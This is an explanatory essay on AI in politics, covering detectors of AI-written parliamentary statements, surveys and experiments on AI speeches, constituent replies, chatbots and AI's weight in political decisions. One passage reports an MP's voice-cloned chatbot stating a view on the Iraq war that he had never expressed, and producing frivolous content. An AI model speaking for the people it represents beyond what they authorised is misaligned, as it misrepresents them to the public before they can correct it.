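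A small test in Wales addresses this doubt. Allen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, paired 300 extracts from speeches in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 with later extracts of similar length from the same type of business. Pangram flagged none of the earlier extracts, so its false alarm rate on Senedd speeches is probably below 1%, and stock phrases alone do not seem to trigger it. It flagged 43 of the later extracts as fully or partly AI-generated. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2024–25 to 15% in early 2026 and 27% after that year's election. Each percentage is based on only about a hundred extracts, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

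*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) describes the most transparent detector. The researchers started with 1,400 British texts from 2014 to 2020 and 1,400 Swedish texts from up to mid-2021, before politicians could have used a modern chatbot. An AI model summarised each text, and a model then wrote a new text from the summary alone, to imitate a politician who types in a few key points. Google's Gemini wrote all the new Swedish texts and half the British ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the rest.

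The detector learned from the differences between the human and AI versions. It gives every word and pair of neighbouring words a weight, which starts as

(uses in AI texts − uses in human texts) ÷ (total uses).

A word that appears 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human ones starts with a weight of 0.5, which is the difference between the counts (20) divided by their sum (40). Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. To classify a new text, the detector adds up the weights of everything in it, plus a constant, and labels the text AI-written if the total is zero or more. Suvanto and colleagues call the detector interpretable because anyone can look up which words produced the result. For example, "United Kingdom" is more typical of the AI texts, and "UK" of the human ones. Swapping single words rarely changes the result. In one AI-written example, replacing "United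 Kingdom" with "UK" lowered the total from 13.6 to 8.8, and replacing several more words lowered it to 2.9, which still counted as AI. Asking Gemini to make the passage sound more human brought the total just below zero, so someone trying to avoid detection might succeed.

Suvanto and colleagues then applied the detector to texts from 2021 onwards, first to each whole text and then to each paragraph. The earliest texts again predate ChatGPT, so any that the detector flagged were false positives.

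| Share of texts flagged | UK | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text, before ChatGPT | 0.13% (2021) | 0.03% (2021–22) |
| Whole text, latest period | 2.1% (January–April 2026) | 6.5% (2025–26) |
| At least one paragraph, before ChatGPT | 2.4% (2021) | 1.0% (2021–22) |
| At least one paragraph, latest period | 15.5% (January–April 2026) | 9.4% (2025–26) |

The paragraph figures need correcting for false alarms. If the detector still wrongly flags 2.4% of British texts without AI writing and catches all those with it, the true share in 2026 is about 13%. The false alarm rate may drift, though. It seems to have reached about 3.5% in 2022, nearly all of which came before ChatGPT, and at that rate the true share is about 12%. The same correction for Sweden gives about 8.5%. If the detector missed any AI paragraphs, the true shares would be higher.

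The universities' press releases make the results look more reliable than they are. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports that the detector was wrong only once when tested on motions from 2021. This is true of whole texts, but the release's headline figure of almost 10% comes from the paragraph test, which wrongly flagged about 1% of Swedish motions. Edinburgh Napier University reports that 243 of about 4,200 British texts contained AI-assisted content. At the 2021 error rate, the detector would flag about 100 of the 4,200 even if nobody had used AI.

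### Statements, motions and speeches

The 15% figure that Euronews gave for speeches is for written statements in Hansard, the official record of the UK parliament. The Euronews headline also mentions laws, Chalmers calls the British texts motions, and Edinburgh Napier calls them political proposals. The confusion probably started with Suvanto and colleagues, who describe the texts as written statements when explaining their data and as motions when giving their results. They left out transcribed speeches because traces of spontaneous talk would have made it harder to train a good detector.

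Ministers use written statements to put government announcements on the record without making a speech. Civil servants usually do much of the drafting, so the British figure mostly reflects the work of government departments and is weak evidence about ordinary members of parliament. The Swedish texts are better evidence about representatives because they are motions, which are proposals that members put to parliament. Neither set contains laws, but an official working on AI in government told Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, that a British act of parliament contains text written by a language model, and that officials had chosen not to publicise it.

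The detector also can't fully distinguish AI editing from AI writing. It was trained on texts that AI wrote from summaries, so it should be best at detecting texts that politicians produced the same way. It might also flag a member's own text if AI had heavily edited it.

None of the texts disclosed any use of AI, although the IPU's non-binding guidelines recommend that parliaments label AI-assisted documents. Suvanto and colleagues checked by searching for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model" and reading every text that contained one. This would have missed disclosures made elsewhere, such as on a member's website, but readers of the official record had no way of knowing whether a member had used AI.

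### Whether people object to the text or its origin

A British experiment suggests that the quality of the text is not the main reason people might dislike AI-written speeches; they might object to AI having written them. As Dolan reports in *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* (2026), Steffen Herbold and colleagues collected 520 audience questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* and the answers that 112 public figures gave on air in 2020 and 2021. They had GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old, answer each question in the role of the same person, given only the opening paragraph of that person's Wikipedia page.

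A representative sample of 948 British adults then rated the answers without knowing that AI had written any of them. Some people read one answer at a time, others compared the real and AI answers side by side, and a third group also read a short biography of the speaker. All three groups rated the AI answers as more relevant, more coherent and more authentic than the real ones.

The authenticity score in this study measured only how likely it was that the named person had said the words, so an answer could score well while misrepresenting that person's views. Respondents thought that the real and AI answers conveyed different messages about half the time. The researchers analysed some of these mismatched pairs and found that in about 26% of them, the AI answer took a completely different position from the real speaker's.

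The comparison was also uneven. The real speakers were answering live, sometimes in front of a hostile audience. Politicians often dodge questions, whereas the researchers had instructed the AI to answer directly. Some of the speakers were journalists or business people. A fairer test for parliament would compare AI speeches with ones that members or their staff had prepared in advance.

Even so, the results make it unlikely that people reject AI speeches for sounding wrong. Pew Research Center's scenario also suggests this. Respondents imagined learning that a speech they had liked came from AI, and 71% expected to like the candidate less, even though the words were the same. This is an AI penalty, a fall in approval when people learn that AI was used.

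In Pew's scenario, though, people learn about the AI only later, so some respondents may have been reacting to the apparent concealment. In the British study, most participants generally supported using AI in public debates as long as it was highly transparent, and over 90% kept the same opinions after learning that they had just read AI text. Those questions were about AI in general, and it is easier to be relaxed about a technology than about a politician who has used it without saying so. To separate the effects of AI and concealment, an experiment would need to give everyone the same speech and vary who wrote it and whether the politician was open about it.

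### Tugendhat's complaint and the speechwriter's reply

In 2025 the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat told the House of Commons that "this place has become absurd". He was citing an analysis by the Pimlico Journal which, according to TechRound, found that words typical of ChatGPT, such as "underscores" and "streamline", had become much more common in MPs' speeches since its release. Word counts can't show which speeches AI wrote, because people also pick up vocabulary from what they read. His objection doesn't depend on the exact number, and *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, an article about Pickering and colleagues' survey, summarises it as a warning that representatives should not outsource their judgment to machines.

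The objection is partly about authenticity, in a broader sense than in the *Question Time* study. Voters and colleagues treat a speech as evidence of what a member thinks, how well they understand the subject and what they might do next. If a chatbot supplied the arguments, the speech is poor evidence of any of these. Suvanto and colleagues cite research finding that citizens value authenticity in politicians more than competence or even integrity, so doubts about a member's authenticity could damage their standing.

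Members' long reliance on human speechwriters weakens this objection. Smith describes Canadian members relying on talking points from their party leaders' offices, and says backbenchers can deliver speeches that civil servants have written for them about particular bills. Anyone who accepts this practice cannot object to AI speeches simply because the member did not write them. Smith objects to both human-written and AI-written speeches, and wants parliament to ban prepared speeches and return to a 1956 Speaker's ruling that allowed them only in limited cases.

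Members already deliver speeches written by speechwriters, which answers the objection that they should use their own words. The comparison doesn't settle whether a member who uses AI is still exercising their own judgment. A good speechwriter finds out what the member believes and builds the speech around it, whereas a model given a one-line prompt has to generate most of the reasons itself. But even if AI chose every word, a member who gives it three pages of notes and rejects two drafts for misstating their view has exercised more judgment than a backbencher who delivers a civil servant's speech without reading it first.

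On this reading, Tugendhat's objection applies to careless use of any ghostwriter, but not to a member who uses AI to collect their thoughts, which Carr found acceptable. Voters may not see it this way. Pew asked about AI that "helped write" a speech, which would cover both a member who only collected their thoughts with AI and one who typed a one-line prompt. Pew did not ask how people would react to learning that a human aide had helped. Some of the 71% might like a candidate less on learning that anyone else had written a speech they admired, so the penalty specific to AI may be smaller than 71% suggests.

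## Replies to constituents

Someone who writes to their representative about damp in a rented flat may want to know whether the landlord has to fix it, and may want the representative's office to step in. They probably also want to feel that someone has read their letter. If the reply includes "I have written to your housing association", they will assume that the office has acted, and may stop looking for help elsewhere. An AI can put that sentence in a draft even if nobody has written to the association.

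In *Constituent Engagement Survey Results*, Moses, Neblo and Minozzi (2025) give the full findings of the Ohio State survey mentioned earlier. Among people who had not contacted a member of Congress in the past year, the most common reason for not doing so more often, chosen by about 40%, was that members do not care about the concerns of people like them. In testimony to Congress, Neblo (2025) included automated responses among the main kinds of outreach that are not satisfying constituents. A warm, detailed reply used to be fairly good evidence that someone had read the letter, but it is much weaker evidence once people know that AI can write one in seconds.

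Letters also tell representatives what people think. In The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, a former member of Congress recalls that briefing memos before a vote usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls about it. An office that automated its replies could still read the letters, but it would have less reason to.

### Campaign emails, policy questions and casework

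*Casework Crisis*, Lilly's article on the workload of British MPs, divides their mail into casework and enquiries about policy and campaigns. The enquiries usually fill more of the inbox, but casework usually takes more effort because one problem can lead to several email chains, phone calls and meetings with a council or hospital.

When four hundred people send the same campaign email about a bill, the member has to settle on a position only once, and everyone can get the same answer. A constituent who asks their own question needs an answer to that question, and each new answer may commit the member to something. Some MPs write these replies individually where they can. The Labour MP Lizzi Collinge told Lilly that writing them is often a helpful way to think through an issue, though it takes time.

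No known poll has asked the public about AI replies to each kind of mail, but the limits that politicians and their staff have proposed or set offer some clues. Davey, the former MP's aide quoted earlier, suggests letting AI answer mass campaigns. Internal guidance in the US House of Representatives lets staff use AI to draft a reply to a constituent but forbids them to tell it who the constituent is, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Staff can therefore use AI to answer a question about a bill, but can hardly use it for a disputed visa, where the answer depends on personal details. The rule is meant to protect data, so it doesn't show that constituents would accept AI answers about bills.

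British MPs disagree about using AI for casework. In August 2025 someone spotted the Labour MP Mike Reader using ChatGPT for casework on a train. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* reports that Reader defended the practice as long as "a human always has the final say on what goes out the door". The Conservative Ben Obese-Jecty thought it unacceptable to use ChatGPT for any constituency correspondence, and compared it to outsourcing casework to an overseas call centre. Labour's Charlotte Nichols saw some value in AI for press releases and social media posts, but would not use it for casework because of the sensitive information involved.

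In a survey of staff from 120 MPs' offices, 88% had dealt with a suicidal constituent (Rethink Mental Illness, *MPs’ offices acting as ‘hidden mental health service’, research reveals*, 2026). A careless reply could seriously harm such a person, and so could mail-sorting software that misfiles their email.

Whether people accept an AI reply may depend more on how serious their problem is and whether they need a commitment from the member than on whether they sent a campaign email or a request for casework. People may be most willing to let AI answer campaign emails and least willing to let it handle casework, but some casework is straightforward. Someone who only needs to know which form to fill in may prefer an immediate, correct answer from AI to a personal reply next month, while someone who asks how the member will vote may insist on hearing from the member.

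### Better than a form letter

An early study tested how AI replies affect trust. In 2023 Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University published two experiments in *Can AI communication tools increase legislative responsiveness and trust in democratic institutions?* As The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) explains, each participant in the first experiment received four replies to a constituent's query. Three of them involved AI:

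- a reply that a person wrote with AI support
- a reply that AI generated under strong human oversight
- a reply that AI generated on its own

The fourth reply was either an ordinary one written by a human or generic boilerplate. The researchers told some participants which replies AI had drafted and did not tell the others. Participants then judged whether "the legislator can be trusted".

All three AI replies earned significantly more trust than boilerplate, especially those with more human involvement. Kreps and Jakesch concluded that constituents may welcome AI letters with human oversight. In a later talk at Stanford HAI, a research institute, Kreps stressed disclosure and keeping a human accountable.

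The GovLab claims that generative AI "increases constituent trust", but that depends on what the AI reply replaces. An AI reply could easily earn more trust than a form letter but less than a personal one. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, people rate their trust at 3.0 after a form letter, 3.6 after an AI reply and 4.0 after a personal letter. An office that sends 80% form letters and 20% personal ones averages 3.2, so switching entirely to AI would raise its average to 3.6. An office that sends 30% form letters and 70% personal ones averages 3.7, so the same switch would lower its average. With these invented numbers, switching entirely to AI raises trust only if form letters make up more than 40% of an office's replies. Both offices would do best by using AI to replace only their form letters.

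The GovLab's summary does not give the size of the effects, the gap between AI replies and ordinary human ones, or the difference that disclosure made. Those figures would be needed to replace the invented ones above. The experiment also let people compare several replies, while a real constituent gets one letter and has to guess how the office produced it. According to Lilly, people sometimes guess wrong about human letters too, assuming a reply is boilerplate when someone wrote it specially for them.

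In the second experiment, Kreps and Jakesch compared relevant, responsive AI replies with poor, irrelevant ones, because models then often made mistakes. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Current models write far better letters, so irrelevance is less of a problem, but better writing does not ensure that the office has done what it promises in the letter.

No known study has repeated these experiments with current models. *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025) provides the nearest later evidence. It tested a chatbot that edited messages between citizens and civil servants. The editing made civil servants' replies clearer, more polite and more empathetic, and people trusted the edited messages more. These results are encouraging for AI that polishes a reply someone has already written, but they are weaker evidence about AI that writes the reply, or about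 elected representatives, whom people may expect to answer in their own words.

### Talking to a chatbot instead

Some offices may want to go further and let constituents talk directly to a chatbot. If no one checks its answers before constituents see them, the office has delegated the reply to the chatbot.

Americans are not keen on communicating with members of Congress through an AI chatbot. Moses and colleagues surveyed 1,001 US adults between August and October 2025, and asked a random subset of 508 about four ways of communicating with members, including a chatbot on the member's website.

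| Way of communicating | Likely to take part | Unlikely to take part | Effective way for members to hear from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person town halls with an independent moderator | 61% | 30% | 68% |
| Question-and-answer sessions on social media | 58% | 31% | 52% |
| Email newsletters | 64% | 26% | 42% |
| AI chatbot on the member's website | 31% | 56% | 21% |

Most of the people who said they were unlikely to use a chatbot said they were "very unlikely" to (42% of the whole group). With about 500 respondents, each figure could be off by four or five points, which is far too little to change the chatbot's position. But the last column may partly measure how much people like each method in general, since 42% called newsletters an effective way for members to hear from people, even though newsletters only carry information from members to people.

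The survey did not ask about AI-drafted replies. Someone who would never talk to a chatbot might not mind if a caseworker used AI to draft a letter and then checked it. The survey also gave no details about the chatbot, so some people may have imagined the frustrating kind that companies use for customer service.

An experiment on political campaigns had more mixed results. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) recruited 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each person named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to talk. The conversation would be with either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and its aim would be either to inform or to persuade. The researchers randomly assigned about 450 people in each country to each of the four combinations.

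People judged the AI version more harshly on five of six measures in both countries. On a seven-point scale, its acceptability was rated 0.58 points lower in the US and 0.55 points lower in the UK, around 0.4 standard deviations in each case. People also rated the organisation behind it lower by a similar amount. The AI penalty also appeared when the chatbot would only give information, so it was not just a reaction to machines trying to change people's minds. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected AI to make persuasion seem even worse, but found no sign of this. In the UK, the AI penalty was smaller on some measures when the aim was to persuade.

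AI made almost no difference to the sixth measure, willingness to take part. The effect was 0.02 points in the US and −0.03 in the UK, with confidence intervals of about 0.2 points either side. This seems to conflict with the Ohio State survey, but the human alternative was less appealing in the experiment. Moses and colleagues asked respondents to rate chatbots alongside town halls, whereas Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked participants to consider a single conversation with a campaign they disagreed with. Average willingness was below the midpoint in both countries. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk to the AI, so a chatbot might suit some constituents who would find phoning an office daunting.

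Unlike voters contacted by a campaign, constituents who write to an office have chosen to get in touch, and usually want something. They might forgive the use of AI if it solves their problem, or feel more insulted by it because they made the effort to write. But the experiment does show that people may use a service while thinking less of the organisation that provides it, which an office would miss if it counted only conversations with its chatbot.

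### An MP's AI double

Mark Sewards, the Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley, tried such a service in August 2025. Neural Voice, which usually makes AI assistants for sales and customer service calls, built a chatbot with a cartoon of Sewards's face and a copy of his voice, according to eWeek's *UK Politician Launches First AI Bot of an MP*. Constituents asked questions aloud and the chatbot answered immediately. It also sent recordings to Sewards's office, where he reviewed them himself.

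Sewards told PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP* that he imagined the AI as "a much more useful voicemail service", which could answer some questions when the office was closed. He did not present it as a replacement for himself or his caseworkers. He said it would never be able to deal with complex cases, so it also took messages. He also wanted to support the company behind it, a start-up run by a constituent.

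The PoliticsHome reporter spent an hour with the chatbot on the day it launched. It mostly repeated Labour's positions, but it also produced a haiku about Nigel Farage, and a drag name and a dating profile for Sewards, who is married. Sewards responded by restricting it to a narrower set of local and national issues.

Sewards's chatbot said that Tony Blair's decision to enter the Iraq war had significantly affected Labour's legacy and damaged public trust. Sewards had never spoken publicly about Iraq. He explained that the chatbot had drawn on his policy positions and on answers he had given it during the set-up. Even if he agreed with every word, a member of the public had heard the view in his voice before he had decided to express it, and he could correct it only once he had listened to the recording.

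Fellow MPs were sceptical. Reader, who uses AI for his own correspondence, called the chatbot "more of a branding exercise than a helping constituents exercise". Nichols said people already see MPs as out-of-touch robots, and doubted that putting an AI between MPs and the public would help. Susan Oman of the University of Sheffield warned that an MP who tries to be more available this way may leave constituents feeling less listened to, and that some people may not realise they are talking to a bot. These reactions from politicians and an academic do not show what the people of Leeds South West and Morley thought, or whether anyone there got useful help.

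### More letters than offices can answer

The main argument for AI replies is that offices can no longer cope without them. Constituents can now produce a long, well-argued letter in minutes, but staff still need time to read it, check it and respond. Part of this imbalance predates ChatGPT. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) points out that voters already had email templates and other tools for contacting legislators, while legislators lacked similar tools for replying.

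Hollie Wickens, a senior caseworker for a Labour MP, estimates that about half of the emails to the office now involve AI in some way, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload* (2026). *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, covers the same Guardian investigation. It reports that the GMB union, which represents MPs' staff, said caseloads had at least doubled in some offices. It also cites an organisation of local government lawyers, which said most complaints to councils had grown to ten times their former length, with one running to about 200 pages.

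In the 2026 survey of MPs' staff, which drew a record 627 responses, 64% had difficulty meeting the demands of the job in the time expected, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs' Staff Report Record Levels Of Psychological Distress From Their Jobs*. Davey writes that the figure was below 50% a year earlier, and that respondents estimated that email had doubled in a year.

It is less clear how much of this AI has caused. The figure of one half is one caseworker's estimate for one office. Lilly reports that the first MP's office Wickens worked in, in the late 2010s, might get around 1,000 emails a month, and that Wickens's current office can get double that. The offices differ, but the comparison suggests much slower growth than a doubling in a year. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake opened about 40 new cases a month in 2017 and now opens 150, but he thinks "Covid changed everything". Lilly also blames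 declining public services, since people turn to their MP when nobody else helps. Nobody collects reliable national figures. IPSA, the body that funds MPs' offices, told a UK parliamentary committee that it had only anecdotal evidence of greater need and no clear view of how offices define casework.

Offices cannot ignore AI-written letters, because many come from real people with real problems. They may also struggle to identify the fake ones. In 2020 Kreps and Douglas Kriner, also of Cornell, sent emails to more than 7,100 US state legislators about six issues, including gun control and taxes. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the rest. Legislators answered 17.3% of the human emails and 15.4% of the AI ones, as Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports. Response rates did not differ on three of the issues, according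 to the researchers' account for Brookings, a think tank.

Gothamist's headline slightly overstates the result. Kreps and Kriner measured whether legislators replied, and an office might have suspected that a machine wrote an email and answered it anyway. Their main worry was that someone could invent thousands of constituents and mislead legislators about what the public wants. But the experiment is also relevant to AI replies. Legislators left more than four in five emails unanswered, whether a person or a machine had written them, so for many writers the alternative to an AI reply was no reply.

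Davey suggests that British MPs could hire more staff, set clearer priorities or use AI more. Staffing budgets have already risen by more than 68% since 2018, and further increases would be unpopular because they count towards MPs' expenses. Davey's former office tried setting priorities by answering mass campaigns more slowly and sending an automatic message to explain the delay, but constituents often thought the wait was too long. Davey therefore argues that people who do not want MPs to use AI for speeches should let them use it for something else, such as answering campaign emails.

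### What the time savings depend on

Nichols objects that having staff check everything AI produces "sounds like more work, not less". That depends on how long checking takes. Reader receives more than 500 emails a week. If a caseworker needed ten minutes to answer each of 500 emails without AI, the work would take about 83 hours. If AI wrote the drafts and the caseworker spent three minutes on each, reading the original email and correcting the reply, it would take 25 hours. If the caseworker only glanced at each draft for 20 seconds, it would take under three hours.

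The first saving is compatible with assistance, but the second comes from no longer judging the replies, which is delegation even if a human still presses "send". An office that adopts AI because it is overwhelmed will be tempted to take the second saving too, particularly if the mail keeps growing. At three minutes each, 1,000 emails would take 50 hours. Quick, thorough replies may themselves encourage people to write again. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, argues that governments have long relied on difficult procedures to limit demand, and that AI removes this limit. If that is also true of writing to an MP, the extra mail could take up much of the time saved by faster replies.

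A fast reply may not mean that anyone has listened. The GovLab, though enthusiastic about AI replies, doubts that they will make politicians more willing to absorb and act on what people tell them. Civil Service World's *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose* describes a similar problem without AI, in which officials handling ministers' mail put timely responses ahead of meaningful ones. But IPSA's *A brief history of taking the constituent seriously* suggests that AI could give staff more capacity for casework and other tasks that need judgement and empathy. That would happen only if offices spent the saved hours on constituents, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

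Davey's case for AI is strongest for mass campaigns, but these may not need AI to write anything, since one person can write a single answer to four hundred identical emails. Davey's office spent hours dealing with the emails even when it sent a bulk response, so software that groups them and matches them to the approved answer would save much of that time. Grouping is harder when campaigners use AI to make every email different, but current models are good at sorting emails by topic. Britain's Parliamentary Digital Service has been exploring with MPs how technology can help them filter and prioritise their mail, according to a Commons answer in Westminster Brief.

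Pollsters have not asked people whether they would rather have an AI-drafted answer tomorrow or a human one in six weeks. Davey cites a British survey in which almost half of respondents gave no support to AI that helps MPs make decisions, but the survey did not cover letters. A useful poll would present the choice separately for a campaign email, a policy question and a personal problem, and tell respondents whether anyone would check the draft.

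Sorting software needs checking too. A constituent in serious trouble may use a campaign group's template email about a bill and add two lines about their own situation at the bottom. If the software files that email with the rest of the campaign's emails, the constituent will get the standard reply about the bill, and nobody in the office will know that they asked for help.

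## Voting recommendations and how much weight they may carry

A voting recommendation is advice to a representative on how to vote, and may be one line long or come with several pages of reasons. The vote it informs can bind a whole country, whereas a letter from a member's office reaches one person. A summary of the arguments for and against a bill is different, because the member still has to decide which side is stronger. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has asked people about advice to citizens on how to vote in an election. That is also different, because a representative votes on other people's behalf, while a citizen votes in secret and owes nobody an explanation.

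Every voting recommendation depends on some standard for a good vote. Software could recommend the vote that best fits the member's manifesto, the one that most constituents would want, or the one likely to have the best results. These standards can conflict, and choosing between them raises the old question of whether a representative should be a delegate, who follows constituents' wishes, or a trustee, who uses their own judgment. A member who asks a chatbot how to vote without naming a standard also leaves the choice of standard to the chatbot.

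### What Kristersson asked chatbots

In 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat for "a second opinion", as Jacobs reports in *Swedish prime minister admits to using AI chatbots for insight on political decisions*. He gave examples of his questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?"

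The remark drew criticism from across the political spectrum. One objection, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT", became UNN's headline. Other critics worried about security, and iAfrica quotes Simone Fischer-Hübner, a cybersecurity researcher at Karlstad University, as warning that "you have to be very careful" with such tools. Kristersson's spokesperson replied that he did not give the chatbots sensitive information.

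Kristersson did not ask for a voting recommendation in either of his examples. Finding out what other countries have done is research, and asking whether to think the opposite invites objections, which is part of deliberation. If he weighed the answers himself, ChatGPT was assisting him in both cases. The complaint that nobody voted for ChatGPT would apply if he had let it decide, but nothing he told the newspaper shows that he did.

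But people may also object to AI assistance. When YouGov asked British adults that August about ministers doing roughly what Kristersson described, three quarters called it unacceptable. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* discusses a subtler worry, that chatbots may structure how people in government think. A leader who has already formed a view can use a chatbot to test it, but one who asks first may take the chatbot's answer as a starting point. A party leader's view can also become an instruction to the whole party, so advice to a leader who is still forming a view may affect more votes than a recommendation to any ordinary member.

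### How large a share people would give AI

Most surveys ask whether AI should have a role, but asking how large that role should be can reveal more, because people rarely want one group to have all the influence. Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets (2025), in *People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions*, found that people want all three groups involved, with a different weight for each.

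*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies with people in the UK. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred AI to give these people input and advice rather than make decisions itself. They were sceptical of AI but did not want to exclude it entirely.

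*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), reports that more than 60% of respondents would approve of a decision in which AI had 25% of the weight and politicians 75%. The thesis attributes this finding to a 2024 study, apparently the same one, and adds that people would give AI more weight on technical tasks.

This looks hard to reconcile with the opposition that YouGov found to ministers regularly using chatbots. Part of the explanation may be that the 2024 studies recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and its users may be more comfortable with technology than the average adult. The questions also differed. A 25/75 split guarantees that politicians keep most of the influence, while "regularly" using a chatbot sets no limit on the chatbot's influence. If that guarantee is what reassures people,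 it matters whether politicians can keep most of the influence in practice.

Approval of a 25% share also doesn't mean that people want AI to have 25%. Someone who would prefer 5% might still approve of 25%. And respondents could picture the same percentage in very different ways:

- AI's view counts for a quarter of every decision.
- AI makes one decision in four by itself.
- AI has one of four votes on a committee, alongside three politicians.

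On the committee, AI could at most turn a 2–1 majority into a tie, so its role resembles a voting recommendation. Making one decision in four by itself does not, because politicians have fully delegated those decisions.

Haesevoets and colleagues' UK studies also suggest that people find AI more suitable for less ideological decisions. They might accept its advice on which bridges to repair first, for example, but not on whether to legalise assisted dying. This limits what voting recommendations could do while keeping public support, because a recommendation is most likely to change the result when a vote is close, and close votes are often ideological.

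But many votes involve both kinds of question. Before voting on assisted dying, a member may want to know how many patients would qualify and how well safeguards have worked in other countries. AI could answer those questions and leave the member to decide what the answers imply. A recommendation combines the facts with a judgment about what matters, so a member who wants only the facts is better off asking for a summary.

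### When AI proposes and politicians approve

*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) builds on an earlier German experiment, by two of the same researchers, on how people judge decisions about the European Union's annual budget when AI plays a part in them. In April 2019, 572 people each read about one of three ways of dividing up the budget: EU politicians decided alone, AI decided alone, or AI suggested a budget and politicians passed it.

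Participants then answered questions about input, throughput and output legitimacy on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows how much each use of AI raised or lowered the average compared with politicians deciding alone.

| What participants rated | AI suggests, politicians pass | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Input: citizens could take part and have a say | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Throughput: the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate | −0.07 (may be chance) | −0.35 |
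| Output: the decision would achieve its goals | −0.08 (may be chance) | −0.22 |
| Output: the participant accepted and agreed with the decision | +0.03 (may be chance) | −0.35 |

AI that decided alone was rated lower on every measure. This included results, although all participants saw the same pie chart of the budget, so they rated the same decision lower because of how it was made. When politicians took the last step, the gap disappeared on every measure except input, where people already rated the EU's politicians at only 1.9 out of 5.

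Participants saw the process as almost as automated when politicians gave final approval as when AI acted alone. They rated how technically automated it was at 2.1 out of 5 for politicians alone, 4.2 for AI with politicians' approval and 4.5 for AI alone. Yet they found AI with politicians' approval about as fair as politicians alone. Who took the final step seems to have mattered more to them than how much of the work AI did.

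That is encouraging for anyone who wants politicians to stay in charge, but the description said only that politicians passed AI's suggestions, which readers could take to mean either careful scrutiny or automatic approval. If formal approval is enough to reassure people, a politician could delegate the decision and lose little legitimacy, as long as nobody found out how little they had considered it. Testing this would require an experiment that varied how closely the politicians examined the proposal. The participants were also unpaid volunteers, 59% of them with higher education, so the averages may not hold for Germans in general.

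The later experiment used a better sample and a more concrete decision. In the summer of 2022, Lünich and colleagues asked 1,205 Germans, with quotas for age, gender and education, about choosing sites for wind turbines. Half read that AI proposed the sites, using data that included local acceptance. The others read that a citizens' council selected the sites. In both cases a regional authority had to approve the choice.

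The citizens' council scored 0.23 points higher on input legitimacy. On the other three measures, the differences were between −0.01 and 0.06 points and could easily be due to chance. The sample was large enough to rule out an advantage for the council of more than about 0.1 points on fairness or on achieving goals. Ordinary planning seldom involves such a council, so the human process was unusually good at letting citizens take part. The researchers acknowledge that the input gap may therefore come from the council and not from AI. AI might have done no worse than a normal planning office.

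Describing the energy crisis as a threat to national security made no detectable difference. People's opinions of wind power mattered far more. After allowing for trust and other characteristics, each extra point of support for wind power on a five-point scale went with 0.88 points more approval of the decision, while whether a council or AI had chosen the sites made a difference of 0.04. People who like the result may not much mind how AI contributed to it, and a member who follows AI's advice and votes for something popular may get no complaints.

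These results look surprisingly favourable, given that only about 15% of Germans support using AI in political decisions, according to a survey that Lünich and colleagues cite. They suggest that people are more pragmatic about a particular decision than about AI in politics generally. People may also find it easier to accept AI that picks sites after politicians have decided to build turbines than AI that advises on whether to build them.

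Neither experiment found that AI made people expect better results. Yet in Haesevoets and colleagues' UK studies, people thought AI, like human experts, contributed to legitimacy mainly through results. Apparently people see good results as the purpose of AI, but don't expect it to deliver better ones than politicians or councils do.

### How a quarter can become the whole decision

A politician might promise to give AI only 25% of the weight in each vote. A simple model shows why that promise could mean little. Let P be the politician's position and A the AI's, each on a scale from −1 (firmly against a bill) to 1 (firmly in favour). The politician votes for the bill if

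0.75P + 0.25A

is above zero, and against it if the sum is below zero.

Suppose the AI is firmly in favour, so A = 1, and the politician is against. A politician at −0.2 changes sides, because −0.15 + 0.25 = 0.10. A politician at −0.8 does not, because −0.60 + 0.25 = −0.35. Advice at full strength can reverse the politician only if 0.25 is larger than 0.75 times the strength of the politician's view, so P must be less than a third away from zero. The AI therefore changes the politician's vote only when the politician is fairly unsure, which is probably what many people who approve of a 25/75 split have in mind.

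But this assumes that the politician's own position stays the same after reading the advice. Suppose that the politician first moves halfway towards it, so that P becomes (P + A)/2. The sum is now

0.75 × (P + A)/2 + 0.25A = 0.375P + 0.625A.

The politician who started at −0.8 has moved to 0.1 and votes in favour. With advice at full strength, the AI decides every case, because its position has a weight of 0.625 and the politician's original position, which lies between −1 and 1, has a weight of only 0.375. The AI's position counts twice, once in its official quarter of the decision and again through its influence on the politician's three quarters.

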